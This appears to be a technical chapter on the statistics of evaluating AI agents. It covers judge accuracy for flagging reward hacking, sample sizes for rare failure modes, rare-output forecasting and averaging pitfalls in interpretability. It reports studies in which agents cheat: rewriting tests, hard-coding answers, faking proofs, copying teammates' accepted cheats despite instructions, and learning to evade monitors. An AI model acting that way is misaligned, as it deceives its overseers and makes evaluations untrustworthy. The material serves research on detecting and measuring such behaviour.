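The judge's sensitivity is still hard to estimate. The one missed violation is among 971 unflagged runs, and a random sample of 100 of them has only about a 10% chance of including it. Evaluators can test the judge on known violations from other runs, but those tend to be the ones that were easy to spot, so the judge will probably look more sensitive than it is.

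Comparing the cases found by two detection methods can give a rough idea of how many both missed. METR compared two methods, a language model and a search for high scores, on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Both methods found the same two cases of reward hacking, the language model found two more, and the search found one more. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations. The search found two of the four cases that the language model found, which suggests that it finds about half of all cases. It found three in total, so there were probably about six, including one that both methods missed. This is only a guess because the numbers are so small, and it is too low if both methods tend to catch the same obvious cases. METR warns that its counts may be significant underestimates.

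Desai and colleagues likewise call their rates lower bounds, because they have not measured how many exploits their audit missed. This is reasonable as long as few of the flagged runs were innocent. If false positives outnumber missed cases, as in the example with 29 flags, the flagged share is too high.

Agreement between judges is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Two judges that each flag a random 1% of runs agree on 98% of them. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

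κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two random judges have a kappa of 0. Prasad and colleagues' two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.872. But on the tasks with random data, where reward hacking was least common, one judge flagged 11.7% of runs and the other 21.0%, and kappa fell to 0.52. The measured rate of reward hacking on these tasks therefore depends heavily on which judge is used.

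Prasad and colleagues also checked the labels against the hidden data. When an agent takes the shortcut, its public score should be much better than its score on the hidden data. In the tasks scored by accuracy, the median gap was 25 percentage points for runs labeled as reward hacking and half a point for the others. The judges had seen both scores, so the difference doesn't independently confirm their labels, but it shows that the labels match the kind of cheating the tasks were designed to detect.

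A common way to reduce false positives is to require two judges to flag a run. If their errors were independent, two judges like the one in the example would both flag, on average, 8.1 of the 10 runs with violations and 0.4 of the 990 runs without one. But both judges read the same trajectory and may make the same mistakes, so the improvement is likely to be smaller.

Judging single turns has the opposite effect. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of innocent turns, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one turn in 64% of innocent 50-turn runs. A false positive rate that seems acceptable per turn can therefore be far too high for labeling whole runs.

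Human labels need checking too, because a correction based on them can't be more reliable than the labels themselves. Kozachek and Srivastava asked seven practitioners with doctorates in information systems to rate 289 of the runs on nine questions, and gave the same questions to a language model. The people and the model agreed well on whether a run involved AI misalignment (kappa of 0.85), but much less on system security (0.30). The people agreed even less with each other on system security (0.12), so the model wasn't necessarily at fault for the low figure.

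The judge's error rate may also differ between agents. An agent that often adds legitimate tests gives the judge more chances to mistake honest work for tampering, and could look worse than an agent that never touches the tests. Evaluators who compare agents therefore need to measure the judge's errors separately for each agent.

The errors can also change during training. METR warns that if developers penalize the runs that a monitor flags, the agent may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The share of flagged runs would then fall because the monitor's sensitivity had fallen, and a correction that used the old sensitivity would wrongly show less cheating. METR suggests using the flags to repair the scoring code instead of penalizing the flagged runs.

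### Behavior that nobody thought to define

The main objection to labels is that they find only what someone thought to look for. A rule about test files won't flag an agent that repairs the bug and then deletes the logs. A broader rule helps somewhat. METR asked its language model to look for any "hacky" or unintended way to get a high score, without listing the possibilities. But even a rule this broad misses harmful behavior unrelated to the score.

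Evaluators can also read runs without any categories in mind. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) analyzed 900 runs by hand, from three models on ten scenarios that involved creating files, extracting text, analyzing spreadsheets or querying databases. Roig randomly selected 30 of about 240 runs for each combination of model and scenario, read them in sequence, noted any pattern and watched for it to recur. When a pattern first appeared in a later model, Roig checked the earlier models' runs for it.

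This produced four recurring kinds of failure. Agents acted before checking the facts, for example by guessing how a database was organized. When something they needed was missing, they substituted a plausible alternative. Irrelevant data misled them. On demanding tasks, they made malformed tool calls or got stuck in loops.

Predefined labels miss behaviors like the substitutions. Suppose a user asks for one customer's total and the agent reports another's because the first isn't in the database. A grader would record an ordinary wrong answer, and a judge looking for reward hacking would find none, but the user would get a believable number about the wrong person. Once someone has noticed this behavior, they can easily define it as the agent replacing what the user asked for without saying so.

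Open-ended reading is slow because a typical run in this study contained tens of thousands of tokens. Roig covered only three of the almost 60 model configurations tested on the benchmark. Open-ended reading is also unreliable for finding rare behavior. If a model did something in 1% of its runs on one scenario, a sample of 30 of those runs would include it only about a quarter of the time. And a reader may not recognize a behavior as important the first time it appears.

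Reading and labeling therefore work best together. Evaluators can read a random sample of runs, plus any unusual ones found by clustering, and define each new behavior they find. A judge can then use those definitions to label the remaining runs. The published rate should come only from those remaining runs, because the sample that suggested a label always contains at least one case of it.

Kozachek and Srivastava refined their labels similarly. Their program had given the same label to an agent that ran into a blocked import and one that tried to read credentials. After a first round of rating, the practitioners split five broad labels into narrower questions about topics such as privacy and security. Kozachek and Srivastava then used the second round of ratings to revise some definitions and measured agreement on the same runs. They describe these kappas as a calibration, since only new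 runs could test whether the revised definitions work.

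## How many runs it takes to see a rare mode

Evaluators can only label or cluster the runs they have made. If an agent deletes a customer database in one run out of 500 and its evaluators run it 100 times, the deletion will probably not happen in any of those runs.

### The chance of missing a mode

Suppose a minority mode has probability p in each run. A single run avoids it with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them avoid it is

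P(miss) = (1 − p)^n

For the deleted database this is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 82%. The same formula gave the 60% chance of missing the failures on PuddleWorld.

To have a 95% chance of seeing the mode at least once, evaluators need P(miss) to be 5%. Solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, n is roughly 3/p, so a mode that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many runs to see.

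| Share of runs in the mode | Chance of seeing it in 10 runs | In 100 runs | In 1,000 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 46% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 49 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 29,956 |

Ten runs would therefore miss the test-rewriting agent's 6% mode more often than not. The table's figures also hold only if evaluators recognize the behavior whenever it occurs. With a judge that catches 90% of cases, detecting a 1% mode takes 332 runs instead of 299.

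### What zero cases rule out

Evaluators often have the opposite problem. They have finished n runs without a single violation and want to know how high the true rate could still be. Medical researchers ask the same question after small trials of new treatments. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, set (1 − p)^n equal to α and solve for p:

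upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05, meaning that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of n runs without a case would be less than 5%. Carter and Woolson give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that can cause permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and all keep their hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. The exact limit is 28%, so one in four treated patients might still have hearing loss.

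For 95% confidence, the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 runs without a violation, the rule gives 3% and the exact formula gives 2.95%. After 10, they give 30% and 26%. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll apply the same reasoning to about 100,000 replies by OpenAI's models. A behavior that occurs in 0.003% of replies has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample that large.

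When none of 100 runs shows the behavior, the usual margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0% ± 0%, which wrongly implies that 100 runs can rule the behavior out.

An exact 95% binomial interval works for any number of cases. Its lower limit is the rate at which evaluators would have a 2.5% chance of seeing at least as many cases as they saw, and its upper limit is the rate at which they would have a 2.5% chance of seeing at most that many. For 6 violations in 100 runs the interval is 2.2% to 12.6%, and for one violation it is 0.03% to 5.4%. Such intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, and usually more often. With zero cases in 100 runs, the upper limit of this two-sided interval is 3.6%, because the chance of error at that end is limited to 2.5%.

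### Where the risk lies

An average rate of 0.1% can describe very different agents. Suppose agent E breaks a rule in 0.1% of its runs on every prompt, while agent F breaks it every time on one prompt in a thousand and never on the others. Most of F's users will never see a violation, but a user whose prompt triggers one can't avoid it by rerunning the prompt, and anyone who finds such a prompt can cause the violation at will.

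Whether evaluators notice F's violations depends on how they divide their runs. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one violation in 3,000 runs.

| Division of the runs | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 prompts, 1 run each | 95% | 95% |
| 100 prompts, 30 runs each | 95% | 10% |
| 10 prompts, 300 runs each | 95% | 1% |

With one run per prompt, the chance of detection depends only on the average rate. For a fixed total number of runs, repeating prompts lowers this chance if the rate varies between prompts and otherwise leaves it unchanged, because the average of (1 − p)^T over prompts is at least (1 − average p)^T, where p is the rate for a prompt and T is the number of runs per prompt.

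As with the two agents that both scored 50%, a single run of each prompt can't distinguish E from F, so evaluators who find a violation should run that prompt again. Ten more runs would give ten more violations for F and almost certainly none for E.

Real models fall between these extremes. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate with the most likely tokens but only 63.9% with repeated sampling, so two models that look equally safe when each request gets one answer can differ when users ask repeatedly.

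Wording also mattered a great deal. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of nearly every request, without trying to trick the target models. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Qwen2.5-7B had a 0.02% chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 45% chance with the paraphrase most likely to get one. A thousand runs of the original wording would probably have produced no harmful answers.

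### Effective sample size

Repeated runs of a task tend to resemble each other, so they contain less information than independent runs. If each task gets T runs, and ρ is the intraclass correlation (the share of the variance that lies between tasks), then

effective sample size = total runs / [1 + (T − 1)ρ]

The divisor is the factor from the earlier formula for the variance of correlated runs. The correlation is 0 for agent E and 1 for agent F.

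Suppose evaluators run 100 tasks 10 times each, and ρ is 0.8. The divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, so the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 122 independent ones. Running each task 100 times would raise this only to about 125, which is the limit for any number of repeats on 100 tasks (100/0.8). Dividing the original 1,000 runs among 500 tasks, with two runs each, would be equivalent to about 556 independent runs.

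If none of the 1,000 runs contains a violation, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/122, or 2.5%, instead of 0.3%. This limit is only a rough guide, because the formula behind the 122 describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing a rare event. If the violation rates follow a beta distribution with the same correlation, the 1,000 runs are as likely to reveal a violation as about 163 independent runs, and the limit is 1.8%.

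ρ has to be the correlation of the violations, because an agent's successes may depend heavily on the task while its violations hardly do, or the reverse. Evaluators who have seen no violations can't estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is to assume that it is 1 and count each task once, which gives a limit of 3% for 100 tasks.

More tasks are therefore better than more repeats for finding rare behavior, as they are for estimating an average, but new tasks cost money to write. If a new task costs as much as c runs, the most precise average for a given budget comes from

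T = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ)

runs per task. With c = 100, this is 5 runs when ρ is 0.8 and 30 runs when ρ is 0.1. Evaluators who already have more tasks than they can run should run each one once, then repeat those that produced a violation.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

A popular model may answer billions of queries, far more than anyone can test before its release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how a model will behave at that scale from a test with hundreds or thousands of queries. They start from each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer to it shows the behavior. Two queries may both have produced only harmless answers, even though one has an elicitation probability of one in a hundred and the other of one in a billion. The forecast depends on this difference, which doesn't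 show up in a count of harmful answers.

The method has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which increases with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of all queries would score higher than each one. For the top score among 1,000 queries, this is about 1 in 1,000.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, ln(share) = aψ + b.
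5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. The score at that point, converted back to a probability, is the forecast for the most dangerous of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution, whatever the rest of the data looks like. Jones and colleagues argue that elicitation scores should follow the Gumbel type, for which the logarithm of the share falls in a nearly straight line.

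On such a line, ln p shrinks toward zero by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000. A test that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have missed the behavior.

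The forecast elicitation probabilities also give the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behavior when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single query is likely to produce the behavior.

The main tests concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. To save computation, the researchers usually measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which they could calculate directly from the tested model's token probabilities. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability that any of 90,000 queries would elicit the harmful answer, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% of forecasts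 were that close.

The average error over all these combinations was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. So the method was usually useful, but its failures were large. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method.

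Jones and colleagues also tried a more realistic measure, sampling answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them for a key word from the instructions. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

All of this assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two distributions differ, and they point out that people who want to misuse a model will adapt their queries. They also never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires a factor of a million.

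### Tests of the forecast

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on messages marked as toxic that people had sent to a chatbot. The behavior was starting a reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was too low for all eleven models they tried.

They explain that a forecast can fail this way when a rare kind of query is missing from the test set. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that a computer had optimized against it. A test set of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks. In that case, the line described only the ordinary prompts, and extending it could not show how the model responds to the attacks. The forecast therefore depends on the same detection formula as a simple count, because the test set must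 include the dangerous kind of query before its elicitation probability is useful.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to be easier to forecast. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. But a more predictable model isn't necessarily safer. In a version without a safeguard, the forecast improved while the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%.

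Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested whether past queries can stand in for future ones. They took conversations with one ChatGPT model, had its successor write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehavior without extrapolating. Over three releases, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, though, assuming no change from the previous model's rates worked about as well overall.

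The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting the rate of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. With a faithful environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the old queries were a fairly good substitute for the new ones.

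The environment probably matters even more for agents, which depend on files, websites and other tools. When Sheahan and Carroll used public chats from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent private ones, their errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehavior most closely tied to agents' work than for the others.

### Searching for a behavior

Evaluators can also look for rare behavior directly, by optimizing prompts until one triggers it or by training the model to show it. A search that finds an agent deleting a database shows that the agent can do so. But the search concentrates on prompts likely to cause trouble, so its success rate isn't an estimate of how often users will see the behavior. Jones and colleagues warn that a search can find behavior too rare to matter in practice, and can miss common behavior by looking at the wrong kind of prompt.

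It is possible to search and still estimate a probability, provided that the evaluators know how much the search favors each outcome. Angell and colleagues do this with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, draw answers from the altered version, and calculate

estimated probability = average of h × P/Q

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, P is the probability that the original model would write that answer, and Q is the probability that the altered one would. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts for only a thousandth. The estimates were as accurate as those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times as many answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that precise estimates for single queries could make the forecasts of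 Jones and colleagues more accurate.

Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies. For an agent, the ratio P/Q would be a product over every action in the run. Such products can vary enormously, so a few runs could dominate the average.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event using only a model's replies. The method divides the event into less rare stages and multiplies their probabilities. Suppose 10% of prompts produce a reply of more than 1,000 tokens, 10% of those produce more than 4,000, and 20% of those produce more than 16,000. The probability of a reply longer than 16,000 tokens is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2%. At each stage, the method makes small changes to the prompts that passed the last threshold and keeps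 the changed prompts that also pass it.

This method can take as few as 200 queries, but it only works for behavior that varies by degree, such as the length of a reply. Deleting a database has no intermediate stages to measure unless the evaluators can define some. The prompts are also artificial strings of tokens, and Eshra and colleagues caution that their probabilities are meant for comparing models, not for estimating how often users will see the behavior.

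### Agents that copy each other

Effective sample size accounts for the similarity between runs of the same task. When agents can read each other's work, one run can also affect another.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents got programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail. Their instructions were not to cheat on the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, where a program had marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

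The teammate's example doesn't account for the whole increase from 7% to 94%. The agents on teams were also told that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 lone agents told the same thing but given no teammates' work to read, 30 cheated. Vaid made a better comparison by varying only the number of accepted cheats in the file. Going from none to one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

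Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid also placed a single cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors. On the first problem, 30% of agents were cheating three rounds later, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings. But on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

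Similar things have happened outside Vaid's experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that redefined mathematical symbols to make an unproven conjecture trivially true. The platform automatically saved accepted proofs in a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones. Such incidents are weaker evidence of copying than a controlled experiment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that some agents probably found a message board of exploits only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

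Tests of isolated agents can greatly underestimate cheating in teams whose agents copy each other. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of cheating on its own, and a company puts 256 of them in a team with a shared record. The chance that at least one starts to cheat is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶, or 23%. If 94% of the team then copies the accepted cheat, the average cheating rate across many such teams is about 21%, roughly 200 times the rate for isolated agents. Correcting for sample size can't fix this, because isolated tests don't measure the effect of copying.

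Evaluators therefore have to test whole teams and count each team as one run. Twenty teams of 256 contain 5,120 agents, but if no agent cheats, the exact 95% upper limit on the share of teams in which cheating breaks out is still 14%.

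## Averages over rollouts in interpretability

Evaluators who find runs in which a coding agent rewrote the tests may want to know what happened inside the model during those runs. Interpretability researchers study such questions, but many of their standard methods average over runs or examples. Like a success rate, these averages can hide a distinct pattern that occurs in only a minority of cases.

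### What the methods average

As a language model processes text, each layer calculates thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers usually treat the activations at one layer and token as a vector, which has a direction and a length.

To find a direction that goes with some behavior, researchers collect activations from examples with the behavior and examples without it. They average each group and subtract:

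v = mean activation with the behavior − mean activation without it

This is the difference in means. Researchers use it as a steering vector by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model is writing, which should make the behavior more likely. Subtracting it should make the behavior less likely.

Researchers also have to choose which tokens of a response to use. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares the last token before the response, the last token of the response, and the mean over the whole response. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) pools the tokens of all responses, so a response of 2,000 tokens counts ten times as much as one of 200. If the runs in which the agent rewrites the tests are unusually short, pooling gives them less weight than their share of runs.

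Researchers without matched examples can instead subtract the mean activation over the whole dataset from the mean over the examples that show the behavior, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes. Let v be the mean over examples with the behavior minus the mean over examples without it. If a share w of the dataset shows the behavior, and every example counts equally, the result is (1 − w)v, which has the same direction as v but is shorter.

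Ablation tests whether a component of the model matters by replacing its activation and measuring how much the output changes. Mean ablation replaces the activation with the component's average over a dataset, zero ablation with zeros, and resampling ablation with the activation from another input. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the choice of replacement can affect which components seem important.

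An attribution score estimates how much a model's output on one example depends on one connection between components. Researchers average each connection's scores over many examples and keep the connections with the highest averages. These connections form a circuit, a small part of the network that should reproduce the model's behavior on a task.

### When modes cancel

Suppose a coding agent cheats in two ways, by rewriting the tests and by hard-coding the expected answers. At one layer, rewriting the tests shifts the activations by +v compared with honest runs, and hard-coding shifts them by −v. A researcher labels both as cheating and calculates the difference in means between cheating and honest runs. If a share q of the cheating runs rewrite the tests, then

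difference in means = qv − (1 − q)v = (2q − 1)v

| Cheating runs that rewrite the tests | Difference in means | Standard deviation of cheating runs along v |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.4v | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.8v | 0.60 |
| 100% | v | 0 |

(The last column is in multiples of v's length.)

Suppose an agent cheats either by rewriting tests or by hard-coding, and the two methods shift a layer's activations by equal amounts in opposite directions. If each method accounts for half of the cheating runs, the shifts cancel in the average and the layer seems unrelated to cheating, even though every cheating run shifts its activations. If 90% of the cheating runs rewrite tests and 10% hard-code, the difference in means between cheating and non-cheating runs points in the test-rewriting direction, at 80% of the size of that shift. Subtracting this difference from the activations to prevent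 cheating would push the model toward hard-coding.

A linear classifier, which separates two groups with a single threshold along some direction, would not solve the problem because the honest runs are at 0, between the two kinds of cheating. The spread of the cheating runs would reveal the problem, but when the difference in means is zero, a researcher doesn't know which direction to look in. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions with the greatest spread, could help if the runs don't vary more in other directions.

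Exactly opposite shifts are a special case. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If the two kinds of cheating shift the activations by equal amounts in perpendicular directions, the shifts don't cancel, but the difference in means points mostly in the direction of the more common kind. If the two kinds make up 90% and 10% of the cheating rollouts, the difference in means has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the common kind's direction and 0.11 with the rare kind's, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

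Mean ablation can mislead in a different way. Suppose a component's activation is −v in the 6% of runs that rewrite the tests and +v in all the others, so its mean is 0.88v. Replacing the activation with this mean shifts it by only 0.12 times the length of v in the other runs, but by 1.88 times in the test-rewriting runs. If the output changes in proportion, the average size of its change is 0.23 on the same scale, and the component looks unimportant. If the researcher averages the changes with their signs, they cancel exactly, since 0.06 × 1.88 = 0.94 × 0.12. Yet the ablation has given the component nearly the same activation in test-rewriting runs as it normally has in the others.

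Averaging can also make attribution scores cancel out. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes the usual way to find a circuit, which is to average each connection's scores across examples and keep the connections whose averages are furthest from zero. This procedure leaves out a connection that scores +1 on half the examples and −1 on the other half. Averaging the absolute values instead would keep it, but would also favor connections whose scores are merely noisy.

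### Steering vectors that work on average

Steering vectors often work on average but have the opposite effect on many inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to examine single inputs. The researchers used 40 datasets of questions with two possible answers, one of which showed the behavior they wanted to encourage. For each question, they applied the steering vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the model's preference for that answer. A negative slope meant that steering had made the model less likely to prefer it.

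On several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions. Where the median slope was low, the slopes more often formed two clusters, and in some cases one cluster was below zero. On some datasets, much of the variation depended on whether the desired answer was labeled A or B, or was Yes or No, even though the labels were balanced, so the clusters do not necessarily mean that the model represents the behavior in two ways. Tan and colleagues suggest that some behaviors resist steering because the model treats them as several separate behaviors, but leave this for later research.

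In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) calculated steering vectors from prompts written in seven different ways. All seven had a positive average effect over 36 datasets, but steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of inputs. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

With 200 to 500 examples, vectors from different random samples had a cosine similarity above 0.99, so the mean was already precise and more examples would not have helped much. Steering worked better on datasets where the differences between individual pairs of activations pointed in similar directions. Canceling between separate modes would produce this pattern, but so would random scatter. A later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), concludes that a single direction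 is too simple to represent many behaviors. A behavior with a curved representation but no distinct modes would also fit that conclusion.

Other steering methods have been unreliable across models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three of them on up to 36 models and found that in many cases they didn't improve performance, and sometimes they made it worse.

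Hundia and colleagues tested difference-in-means steering on newer models, including Qwen3.5-9B. They measured how well the direction separates examples with a behavior from examples without it:

d′ = |m₁ − m₂| / √(½(s₁² + s₂²))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two groups' mean positions along the direction, and s₁ and s₂ are the groups' standard deviations along it. Each model wrote two full responses to every prompt, one when instructed to show the behavior and one when instructed to do the opposite, and the vectors were built from these responses.

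The researchers used d′, which measures the separation between two groups of examples, to choose the layer at which to steer. Trying only the three layers with the highest d′ gave a median of 90% to 100% of the best possible improvement, depending on which tokens they averaged, and took 15 tests instead of 110. Separation was enough to choose a layer because the layer needs to work well on average. But the researchers could not consistently predict whether steering would work on a particular response from its position along the direction.

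### Circuits that merge mechanisms

Researchers judge a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit:

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

Each term is a measure of performance, such as the model's preference for the correct answer, and "nothing" means that every component is ablated. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model.

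Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether high faithfulness implies a single mechanism. They mixed equal numbers of addition problems and entity-binding problems, in which the model has to recall which object is in which box, and calculated one circuit from the average attribution scores. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

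| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit and the entity-binding circuit fail on each other's task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Twenty-eight percent of its connections appear in both single-task circuits, 15% appear only in the addition circuit, and 55% appear only in the entity-binding circuit. The mixed circuit is therefore mostly the two circuits joined together, and its high faithfulness does not show this.

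Averaging can also merge different circuits within one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as the same sentence in active and passive form. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. Wu and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small matches a verb to its subject. The circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups, depending on the sentence template, and the two groups had almost no connections in common.

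A circuit's faithfulness can also vary greatly from input to input, but Wu and colleagues argue that this is mostly harmless. Faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the full model's, so it can become extreme when the full model's effect is small. If the effect is 0.80 in the full model and 0.76 in the circuit, the error is 0.04 and faithfulness is 0.95. If the effect is 0.01 in the full model and 0.05 in the circuit, the error is still 0.04, but faithfulness is 5. Researchers should therefore check the size of the error before treating an extreme score as a sign of a second mechanism.

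*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats variation between inputs as a sampling problem, because when attribution scores vary widely, their average over a limited dataset is unreliable. More examples would stabilize the average, but they would not separate two mechanisms that it merges.

### Finding where runs diverge

Repeated runs of an agent start from the same prompt, so their activations are identical, apart from rounding, until the first token that differs. Averaging activations at the end of the prompt loses nothing, but it can't explain why the agent rewrote the tests in one run and not in another. Once the runs diverge, the model processes different text in each, which alone would make its activations differ. It therefore helps to know when a run became likely to end with the agent rewriting the tests.

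Researchers can estimate how likely a run is to end in a given behavior by stopping it at an intermediate step, letting the model continue from there many times, and counting how the continuations end. For a run in which the agent rewrote the tests, the share of continuations that do so might be 6% at the start, 8% after ten steps and 95% after eleven. If the researchers did this for every run and averaged the curves, the average would stay at about 6% throughout, because the average chance over all runs has to equal the overall rate. Most of the individual curves would fall to 0%, and a few would climb to 100%.

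In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled one GPT-3.5 answer at every token. At each position, they sampled 30 continuations from each of up to ten alternative tokens, leaving out any with a probability below 5%. They then used a statistical model to look for abrupt changes in the distribution of final answers.

On one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model wrote "Mia" at token 34. After that, almost all the probability was on the wrong answer, Mia Sara. In another example, the most likely answer was $3,528 or $504 depending on whether the model wrote an opening parenthesis or the word "by". The share of questions with at least one abrupt change ranged from 0% on a coin-flip task to 63% on a task that asked for the last letters of several names. Analyzing each answer took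 about a million tokens, or $2, and the whole study cost about $500.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled at sentences instead. They used ten difficult mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and chose one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions had an average of 144 sentences. At each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations and measured

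importance = Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the probability of each final answer when the model writes a sentence with a different meaning, q is its probability with the original sentence, and the sum covers all answers. The importance is 0 if the sentence makes no difference.

Sentences that stated a plan or reconsidered an earlier step were more important than calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer immediately, had rated calculations as most important. That method can miss an early plan whose effect appears only after the model has carried it out.

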